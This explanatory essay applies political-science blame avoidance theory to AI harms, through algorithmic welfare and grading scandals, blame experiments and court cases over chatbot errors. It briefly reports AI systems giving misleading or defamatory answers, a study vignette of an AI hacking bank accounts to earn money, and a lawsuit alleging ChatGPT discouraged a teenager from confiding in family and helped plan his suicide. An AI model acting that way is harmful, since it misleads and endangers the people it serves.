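# Blame avoidance theory and accountability for AI harms

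## Weaver and Hood on why and how officials avoid blame

Blame avoidance theory, from political science, describes how public officials behave when they might be blamed for harm. Its central claim is that officials care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, and that this priority shapes what they say, whom they put in charge and which rules they adopt. Weaver (1986) set out the theory for politicians in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, and Hood (2011) extended it to managers and front-line staff in *The Blame Game*. Neither was writing about artificial intelligence, but the theory is relevant to it because when an automated system causes harm, several parties could usually be held responsible, including the developer, the agency that bought the system and the official who approved its output.

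### Why politicians give up power they could use

Until the early 1970s the US Congress raised Social Security pensions by separate votes, often in election years, and members could take credit for each increase. In 1972 Congress tied the pensions to consumer prices, so that they would rise without a vote. The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 set yearly ceilings on the federal deficit and provided for automatic cuts across much of the budget if Congress missed them. These laws are hard to explain if politicians depend on claiming credit, because in passing them members gave up discretion and the gratitude that comes with it.

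Weaver attributes blame avoidance to negativity bias, the tendency to notice losses more, and weigh them more heavily, than gains of the same size. Voters punish losses more reliably than they reward gains, so politicians who want to stay in office try to minimise blame first and then seek what credit they can. They may also want good policy, but those who fail to avoid blame tend to lose the office they need to pursue it.

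The bias can make a reform unpopular even when its gains exceed its losses. Suppose a reform gives 600 people $100 each and costs another 400 people $100 each. The gains are $60,000 and the losses $40,000, for a net benefit of $20,000. If voters weigh a dollar lost 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained, the losses count as $100,000 and the reform counts as a net loss of $40,000. It would break even at a weight of 1.5. The weight of 2.5 is only an illustration, but at that weight, a reform with equal stakes for everyone needs five winners for every two losers to break even. The calculation assumes that all voters notice how the reform affected them and know whom to thank or punish. Real voters often don't, and many of the strategies below work by keeping them from finding out.

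Some decisions carry far more of this risk than others. Weaver picked out four situations that generate blame:

- One group of constituents can gain only at the expense of another.
- Every available option imposes losses on somebody, as when a government must close a deficit.
- Constituents stand almost entirely on one side, so that any politician on the other side is exposed.
- The politicians' own interests conflict with those of their constituents, as when legislators vote on their own pay.

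He listed eight strategies for coping with them. The examples in the table come from American politics.

| Strategy | What the politician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up at all | Party leaders stop a pension cut from reaching a vote |
| Redefine the issue | Finds an option that blurs or spreads the losses | Congress delays a cost-of-living increase in 1983 instead of cutting pensions outright |
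| Throw good money after bad | Spends to spare a group its losses, or to postpone them | Congress backs loans to the failing carmaker Chrysler in 1979 |
| Pass the buck | Makes somebody else take the painful decision | Gramm-Rudman gives the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office, a central part in setting the cuts |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames another person or body | A new president attributes a recession to the previous one |
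| Jump on the bandwagon | Joins the popular side | The House passes a $6 billion anti-drug package weeks before the 1986 elections |
| Circle the wagons | Spreads the blame over as many policymakers as possible | President Reagan and the Democratic Speaker jointly back the 1983 pension rescue |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the discretion to do something popular but, in the politician's own view, unwise | Congress indexes pensions in 1972 |

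Weaver's "stop me before I kill again" strategy explains indexation. A member of Congress who thinks pensions are too expensive cannot safely vote against an increase, and can expect colleagues to propose one before every election. A single vote for an automatic formula ends these proposals, but members give up the credit for raising pensions. Gramm-Rudman also involves buck-passing, since the budget shrinks without any member having voted to cut a particular programme.

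### Hood's players and their methods

Hood defines blame as the perception that a harm was avoidable, combined with the perception that some person or body was responsible for it. Because both parts are perceptions, an official can escape blame for a harm they caused, or attract it for one that nobody could have prevented. An official can also dispute either part, by arguing that no avoidable harm occurred or by conceding the harm and arguing that someone else was responsible. Blame avoidance, broadly defined, is therefore any action that prevents, deflects or spreads blame, whether before or after a harm occurs.

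Weaver explains politicians' blame avoidance by their fear of voters. Most people who work in government never face an election, so Hood's extension needs other sources of fear. According to Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game*, Hood distinguishes four groups of players. The "top bananas" are elected leaders, agency directors and chief executives. Front-line workers, such as social workers, bus drivers and police officers, deal with the public directly. Middle managers, contractors, auditors and inspectors are between these two groups, and the fourth group is outside the organisation and includes its clients, lobby groups and the media. Whom a player has to fear depends on the player's position. *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication* (Hansson, 2016) observes that British government press staff who work out of public view are more likely to be blamed by ministers and colleagues than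 by journalists, and so have reason to protect themselves in the eyes of their superiors. One player's defence can also expose another to blame. A minister who delegates a risky task gives a manager a motive to write a rulebook, and a clerk who follows the rulebook can cite it in defence.

Hood sorts the methods into three families. One is presentational strategies, of which Hansson describes four variants. Officials can try to win the argument by denying the problem or by offering excuses and justifications. They can draw a line under the affair by apologizing early, in the hope of disarming critics. They can change the subject by creating a diversion, or by releasing bad news when a holiday or a sporting event has the public's attention. Or they can keep a low profile by restricting information, saying nothing or putting private pressure on the media.

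Officials use agency strategies to arrange for someone else to hold formal responsibility. The simplest is to delegate to a subordinate, a contractor or an independent regulator. For instance, officials who decide on the early release of dangerous prisoners often rely on expert commissions, which can share the blame if a released prisoner offends again. Partnerships divide a task among several bodies, so that each can blame the others. Frequent reorganisation and staff rotation have a similar effect, because the people in charge when a mistake occurred have moved on by the time it comes to light. Governments can also leave an outcome to the market, so that no official appears to have chosen it.

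With policy strategies, also called operational strategies, the protection lies in the choice of rules, procedures or activities. Hood's list has four entries:

- **Protocolization** means following set procedures, so that an official can answer a bad result with "the rules were followed".
- **Herding** means deciding in a group, or doing what everyone else in the field does, so that no individual stands out.
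- **Individualization** places the decision on a single person, often the client, as when a patient signs a consent form and accepts the risk.
- **Abstinence** means not offering the service or the advice that might go wrong.

Protocolization matters most for AI because risk-based rules require set procedures for systems according to how dangerous they are. Abstinence is the easiest of the four strategies to overlook because people who go without a service seldom know what they missed.

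### Before and after the harm

Timing limits which of these methods officials can use. They can argue their case at any time, but *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) points out that agency and policy strategies can protect them only if set up beforehand. For example, handing a programme to an independent board after it fails does not shield a minister from blame for that failure. Political scientists therefore distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance.

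Anticipatory blame avoidance has two aims. The first is to make a potentially embarrassing matter less likely to reach public notice, through quiet deals, low-visibility reforms or automatic formulas. The second is to put the official in a better position if the matter does surface, mainly by placing other people between the official and the decision. Both aims require information about where trouble may come from and the formal authority to rearrange rules and duties. But an official who has hidden or delegated a policy can claim little credit if it succeeds. We would therefore expect the arrangements to be most extensive where blame is most likely, since the lost credit matters least there.

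Reactive blame avoidance happens in public and leaves less room for such calculation. An officeholder whose career is at stake will use every available resource, including rhetorical skill, personal popularity and party loyalty. Even a gifted speaker may not survive if the harm is severe and the officeholder's responsibility for it is direct. A less skilled one may survive if many bodies took part in the decision, so earlier delegation helps at this stage, at least in theory, by providing others to blame.

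Researchers can study reactive moves more easily than anticipatory ones, because reactive moves leave a record in newspapers and parliamentary debates. The traces of anticipatory moves are the institutions they create, and when these moves work well, there is no scandal to study.

### Two tests

Hood and colleagues examined two failures of school-leaving examinations in the United Kingdom that preceded the one caused by an algorithm's grades in 2020. In Scotland in 2000, a new qualification, a merger of examination boards and a new computer system together left 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates with missing or incomplete data. In England in 2002, the heads of the examination boards apparently shifted grade boundaries further than official guidance recommended, and regrading gave 1,945 candidates better overall grades.

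The researchers collected stories on each affair from six newspapers over roughly 100 days, 431 for Scotland and 231 for England. They scored the stories on a five-level scale of blame, from calm coverage to calls for resignation, and coded how ministers and examination bodies responded. They hypothesized a staged retreat, in which officeholders would first deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and admit both only as a last resort.

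Ministers roughly fitted the pattern. They made a relatively full admission only after other responses, 14 days after the press storm began in Scotland and 18 days after it began in England. The details fitted much less well. In both countries ministers announced an inquiry before they tried denial. The Scottish examination authority admitted both the problem and its own responsibility from the outset, and its chief executive had left by day three. The English regulator never admitted responsibility.

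The researchers fitted a time-series model to test whether a ministerial response changed the next day's level of blame beyond what the momentum of the coverage would predict. In Scotland, no response had a detectable effect. In England, seven of twelve did. Five of these reduced blame, and two, both early attempts at rebuttal, increased it. Four of the five that reduced blame included an apology or a practical remedy, but three of those four also contained a flat denial. One of the two that increased blame also combined amends with denial, so the results do not establish that making amends works and denial does not. The minister's resignation on day 71 had no measurable effect on the following day's coverage.

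A simpler comparison in the same study suggests that acting works better than doing nothing. Blame decreased the next day in 50 per cent of cases when the English education minister did something, against 2 per cent when she did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ministers tend to act when blame is at its highest and has the most room to fall.

The finding that most weakens the theory is that delegation did not save England's minister. England had several examination boards and a separate regulator above them, which gave her more people to blame. She dismissed the head of the regulator on day 45, but he denied responsibility and attacked her in turn. She had to defend herself again and later resigned. Scotland had a single examination authority, and no minister there resigned, although the education minister moved to another post in a reshuffle. Two cases cannot settle whether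 delegation protects ministers in general, but they show that a scapegoat with inside knowledge can accuse the minister who blamed him.

Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, studied the question with survey experiments, which remove some of the confusion of real events. Respondents came from a nationally representative American panel and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each read about a real or invented crisis and was randomly assigned to read that an elected executive accepted the blame, that the executive shifted it to others, or neither. The researchers then measured approval, willingness to vote for the executive and views of the executive's leadership.

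Executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either made no difference to an executive's standing or hurt it. These results held when the researchers accounted for party loyalty and the severity of the crisis. Accepting blame seems to have helped because respondents thought better of the executive as a leader, which made them more supportive. Executives still had the most support when there was no crisis.

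These results do not fit easily with a theory in which rational officials avoid blame. Officials may misjudge the public, but it seems at least as likely that they have other audiences in mind. An apology in a survey vignette has no later consequences, whereas Hansson notes, following Hood, that a real one can serve as a confession and invite dismissal by superiors or further demands. A middle manager or a company facing a lawsuit has even less reason to care about approval ratings. The experiments are good evidence of what voters reward in elected leaders, but not of what is prudent for everyone else.

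### The objection from simpler explanations

Much of what the theory covers has an innocent explanation. Ministers delegate the marking of examinations because they cannot mark the papers themselves, and hospitals adopt checklists because checklists catch errors. Boerbaitz makes this objection to Hood. To prove that an arrangement exists to avoid blame, one must either uncover the motives of those who made it, which is hard, or infer them from the consequences. Such inference is unreliable because delegation to specialists often does improve a service, and officials who give that as their reason may be sincere.

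The objection is strong against anticipatory blame avoidance, where the theory is most ambitious and direct evidence is scarcest. An arrangement can protect someone from blame without having been designed to do so. Better evidence would come from comparing sectors that have similar technical needs but differ in their exposure to blame, or from the records of the people who designed an institution. It also suggests blame avoidance when officials give up credit they could have claimed, which is why Weaver's puzzle has force. But indexation may have a simpler explanation, since it also protects pensioners from inflation between votes.

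According to Boerbaitz, Hood replies that the motives are sometimes compatible. An agency director who hands powers to an advisory board after a failure may be both deflecting future blame and improving the agency. This is a sensible guide to judging institutions, but it does not show that the wish to avoid blame caused the director's decision. If the director would have created the board anyway, that wish does not explain the decision.

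Hood is also less hostile to the blame game than his title suggests. Blaming can help establish who is responsible, and so can some of the ways people resist blame. He judges both by their effect on accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Hood worries about organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything. He proposes judging presentational strategies by whether they draw citizens into serious argument about the choices officials made and whether they clarify where the fault lies, a test Hansson quotes with approval. Trying to win the argument broadly passes, because even a self-serving excuse gives reasons that others can check. Diversion, silence and private pressure on the media fail. On this view, a minister who publicly insists that the regulator was at fault does more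 for accountability than one who delays the report until the day of a cup final, when the public will be distracted.

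## What happens when governments blame an algorithm

Software is in one way a better scapegoat than an official, because it cannot criticise the minister who blames it. The head of the English examinations regulator, for example, attacked the minister who dismissed him in 2002. But the people who commissioned the software or set its targets can still attack the minister. An automated calculation contributed to the harm in each of the three government failures below, though by very different amounts. A head of government publicly blamed the algorithm only in the English case.

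### England's exam grades in 2020

After Covid-19 closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including the A-levels that decide university places. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Teachers tend to be more generous than examiners, so Ofqual, the regulator, used a statistical model to bring the results into line with earlier years.

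For each school and subject, the model started from the grades of the previous three years and adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. In outline, the share of pupils who would get a particular grade was

C + r(q − p)

where C is the school's past share of that grade, q is the share that national patterns predict for this year's pupils, p is the same prediction for the school's past pupils, and r is the fraction of pupils with earlier results on file. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's past pupils got the top grade, and q, p and r are 12 per cent, 9 per cent and 0.9. The model then allots the top grade to 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7 per cent of this year's pupils, starting from the top of the teachers' ranking. In large classes the grades that teachers had proposed did not count at all, so an outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades had little chance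 of one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools, where such classes are more common.

Ofqual chose the formula to meet an aim set by Gavin Williamson, the education secretary. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, as far as possible. The teachers' grades were so generous that any formula that met this instruction would have lowered a great many of them.

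When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results robust and dependable. Four days later, after protests by pupils, Ofqual and the government gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. About 38 per cent of A-level entries were then graded A or above, up from about 25 per cent in 2019. On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

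Some pupils had lost university places before the reversal. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned the day before Johnson's speech, and on the day of the speech the government announced the removal of Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department. Williamson stayed in his post for another year. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, defended the regulator, telling a parliamentary committee that it had first advised holding exams with social distancing and that the minister had decided to cancel them.

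Johnson's remark is a presentational strategy in Hood's sense, because he conceded the harm and disputed who was responsible. The remark was easier to make because a separate regulator, Ofqual, was formally in charge of the grades, as in an agency strategy. But Ofqual was already a decade old, so its existence is poor evidence of a plan to avoid blame. Johnson was also wrong to use the word "mutant", which implies that the model malfunctioned, when it had held grades down roughly as Williamson asked. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the affair in 2021 and noted that the four UK nations had used different models and had all abandoned them. It concluded that the task itself made public confidence very hard to win.

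### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and was entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 × 13 = A$5,850, although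 she owes nothing.

The department then left recipients to prove the figure wrong, often with payslips from years earlier, since the scheme reached back to 2010–11. People who did not reply or had lost their payslips could receive a debt notice for the averaged amount. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each.

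The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated who was responsible and made 57 recommendations. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The proposal was attractive because it promised to save money. According to InQld (2023), the commission found that the government expected to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

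When complaints mounted, ministers defended the calculation rather than blaming it. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a transcript from the day the report came out, includes the commission's findings on two of them. The commission found that Morrison had failed to make sure that Cabinet knew what the proposal involved and that it was lawful. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to "distract from and discourage commentary" about the scheme. The Goulburn Post reported that a third minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited statistics on the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right.

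The victims bore most of the consequences. Some went into extreme debt, and some took their own lives. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, adds A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered claims, so the compensation averages A$3,800 per person. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so taxpayers have paid far more than the scheme saved.

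Officials fared slightly worse than ministers in the formal proceedings. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and the department's former head, Kathryn Campbell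 (ACOSS, 2026). Morrison welcomed the findings and insisted that department officials were to blame, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*.

Several of Hood's strategies appear here. Tudge's media campaign was a diversion, and Morrison's defence passes responsibility down to advisers. Requiring recipients to disprove their debts resembles individualization, since an unanswered letter became the recipient's own failure. But Robodebt is a poor example of hiding behind an inscrutable machine, because anyone could check the arithmetic by hand. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that the judge who approved the first settlement said it should have been "obvious" that many recipients had no steady income. The same judge thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The later finding that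 Wilson misled the Ombudsman on purpose is evidence of intent, which research on blame avoidance usually lacks, but she may have wanted to save the scheme more than to protect herself.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits as an advance and settle the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk-classification model, trained on past cases, to score applications from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of an error. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

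A high score brought a family under scrutiny, but an all-or-nothing reading of the law determined how much the family owed. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. The tax administration adopted this reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019. Staff on separate anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents because those parents used a childminding agency under suspicion. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

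The tax administration chose the model, but ministers and parliament had demanded a hard line, particularly after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs caused an outcry in 2013. When parents complained, officials mostly defended the recoveries as required by law and were slow to release information. In a 2017 internal memo, the lawyer Sandra Palmen advised compensating one group of parents, but the memo did not become public until 2020.

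In December 2020 *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It faulted ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the administrative courts. In 2024 a fuller parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy again faulted all three branches of the state. Tens of thousands of parents had suffered, many with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The junior minister responsible, Menno Snel, had resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and stayed in office.

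Protocolization fits best of Hood's strategies, because "the law left us no choice" is a version of "the rules were followed". Withholding documents is a way of keeping a low profile. A collective resignation spreads blame, which Weaver called circling the wagons, but it is equally the normal way for a cabinet to accept responsibility. Negativity bias may help to explain the harshness, if politicians feared blame for one well-publicised fraud more than they valued the silent gratitude of honest parents. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The algorithm was a small part of the defence. It was also a limited part of the harm, because a fairer score would have changed which families officials checked but left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

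### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

The cases cannot show whether using an algorithm protects officials from blame, because we don't know how much they would have faced without one. Experiments can vary whether an algorithm is involved and keep everything else the same. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants at a German university solve logic puzzles whose result would determine another person's pay. Participants could rely on their own answers or delegate to an agent, which was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. The affected person could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

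When the result was bad, people who had delegated to the machine received 12.96 units on average, against 8.53 for those who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). "Punished less" therefore means rewarded about 44 cents more. Delegating to a human made almost no difference, at 8.26 units against 7.29 (p = 0.559). Each test compares delegating with not delegating inside one group, and neither compares machines with humans directly. The advantage of the machine over the human delegate is about 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7 estimated from the p-values, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

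Two other studies found similar effects. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) gave 1,098 Chinese citizens descriptions of administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made or assisted with the decision than when a human had made it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm, rather than a person, had carried it out.

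In the largest experiments, using an algorithm did not in itself protect officials or public bodies from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) asked American respondents about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed the advice or rejected it. Across two samples totalling 2,765 people, following the algorithm raised blame by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with deciding alone, and rejecting it raised blame by about 6. These effects are small, and in a third sample of 1,423 neither was statistically significant. Advice from the algorithm protected the judge no more than advice from the probation officer. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat,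 Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They did assign more responsibility when the body had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. This suggests that any protection comes more from using a contractor than from using an algorithm, and delegating to contractors is a much older agency strategy.

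Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure blame. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a human-like mind. The company behind the AI then got less blame if people had to divide a fixed amount, but not if they rated each party separately, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*. Ozer and colleagues used separate ratings, and their respondents blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. Separate ratings seem the better guide to what officials face, because a court or a voter can hold two parties fully to blame.

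Blame also depends on the duties of the person who delegates. People expect judges to use their own judgment, but they don't expect the same of laboratory participants solving puzzles. In Ozer and colleagues' third sample, respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment assigned more blame. This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the effect that following the algorithm had on blame, though the researchers warn that this last result is not very robust.

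A third possibility is that blame moves to a machine only when it seems to have acted alone. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user. When a human and an AI work as a team, blame can instead shift toward the human. Participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was human. The Chinese survey does not fit this explanation, because even AI assistance reduced blame there. Countries' different levels of trust in government or technology might explain this, but no study here separates the effect of trust from that of study design.

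### Do officials and managers use machines as cover?

Officials could use an algorithm to avoid blame even if it doesn't protect them, as long as they believe it does. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect people to place part of the blame on the recommendation if the decision goes wrong. Judges may also find the recommendation informative.

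In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people delegate staffing decisions to an algorithm to avoid blame. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine rating employees for either promotion or dismissal, and offered them an algorithm about as accurate as a person. If people delegate to avoid blame, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions. Participants delegated 25 per cent of dismissals and 21 per cent of promotions, a difference that is not statistically significant. Letting participants watch the algorithm make predictions first had a much larger effect, cutting delegation from 30 to 15 per cent. Distrust of an algorithm they had seen make mistakes outweighed any wish to avoid blame. But the employees were fictional and no one could blame the participants afterwards, so the experiment may understate the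 motive.

In *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2024), 143 managers received a poor sales forecast and could correct it. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10 per cent had to justify themselves in writing, but some were told they could avoid this by leaving the advice unchanged. When the adviser was a human marketing expert, this option reduced the average correction from 5.05 to 2.76 per cent. When the adviser was an AI, the average correction did not fall (5.18 per cent without the option, 5.99 per cent with it). The managers apparently accepted bad advice to avoid blame, but only when it came from a person. The difference between the two advisers was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers were in the group with a human expert they could blame.

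Managers may be right to prefer a human adviser to an AI as a shield from blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered decision-makers less responsible when they had followed advice from a human rather than an AI, but did not punish them any less. Public officials could behave differently, since they face voters, courts and the press. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues are testing this on German and Swiss municipal officials in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI* (2026). They expect officials to hand decisions to AI when a mistake could provoke a public backlash, but they were still collecting data in April 2026.

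## How AI companies answer claims of harm

Officials who rely on an algorithm can often blame the company that supplied it. The company has fewer others to blame, and it may have to defend itself in court, where a judge can reject an excuse and order payment. Its usual answers to claims of harm predate modern AI. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the conditions that make these answers possible, most fully in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

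### Four barriers to accountability

For Nissenbaum, people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through a faulty action, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She feared that computers would produce more and more harms that nobody would answer for, and named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning changes each barrier.

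The first barrier, "many hands", is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contributed to a harm. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers had made coding errors, engineers had left out hardware locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Machine learning adds more contributors. One team may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it in use, and all may have started from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the finished system discriminates, the fault may lie in the original data or in the decision to use that model for this task.

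Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. If nobody could have prevented an error, nobody is at fault for it. Developers who use this excuse are disputing the first half of blame as Hood defines it, the perception that the harm was avoidable. The excuse is more believable for machine learning, where some errors are certain. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Among 10,000 patients it will misclassify about 600 even when it works as promised, and the developer can describe each mistake as expected. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and that decision can be wrong.

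A computer can serve as a scapegoat because people tend to stop looking for explanations of an error once they have found one. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Companies can now also blame mathematics. When journalists found racial bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one on which the tool showed no bias.

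The last barrier is ownership without liability, the software industry's practice of claiming strong property rights in its products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the licence. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets to keep auditors out. They also describe a new scapegoat, the human user, whom a company accuses of misusing a system it had explained badly. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

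These barriers can be lowered. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination in statistical models as a fault to correct rather than dismissing it as unavoidable.

### The chatbot as a separate party

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

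An Air Canada employee admitted by email that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline then argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission remarkable. The adjudicator reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company must take reasonable care to ensure its website is accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

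Air Canada's defence is an almost pure case of using the computer as a scapegoat. It resembles an agency strategy, except that the blame goes to software instead of a subordinate. The tribunal rejected it without examining how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The problem of many hands does not prevent accountability when the law holds whoever addressed the customer responsible for what the customer was told. The decision is a weak precedent, however. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it also relied on, so it is unclear how a better-prepared airline would have fared.

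### Warnings and the duty to check

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Google made a more serious version of this argument in a German case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Two Munich publishers found that Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of one of them. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The AI had connected the publishers to other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

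In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for false statements in its overviews. German law protects search engines that merely help people find other people's pages, at least until they learn of an obvious violation. The court declined to extend this protection to the overviews, because they organise and evaluate material in Google's own words and because only Google can influence the algorithms. It also found that there would be a gap in legal protection if Google were not liable, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false statements.

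At the hearing Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse it. The overview was understandable on its own and carried no notice that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if readers had to check every link. The links may not help much, either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that the linked sources failed to support 56 per cent of the overviews' correct answers.

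A prominent warning would probably not change the result for a company, even though the court mentioned the missing notice. A warning may protect readers, but it does little for the publisher whose reputation suffers when they read on. Warnings are a better defence against claims from a customer like Moffatt, who can act on them.

The publishers won an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no damages. This kind of order requires no proof that Google was at fault. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal.

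### Broken terms of use

OpenAI's defence in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that the user's own conduct caused the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market.

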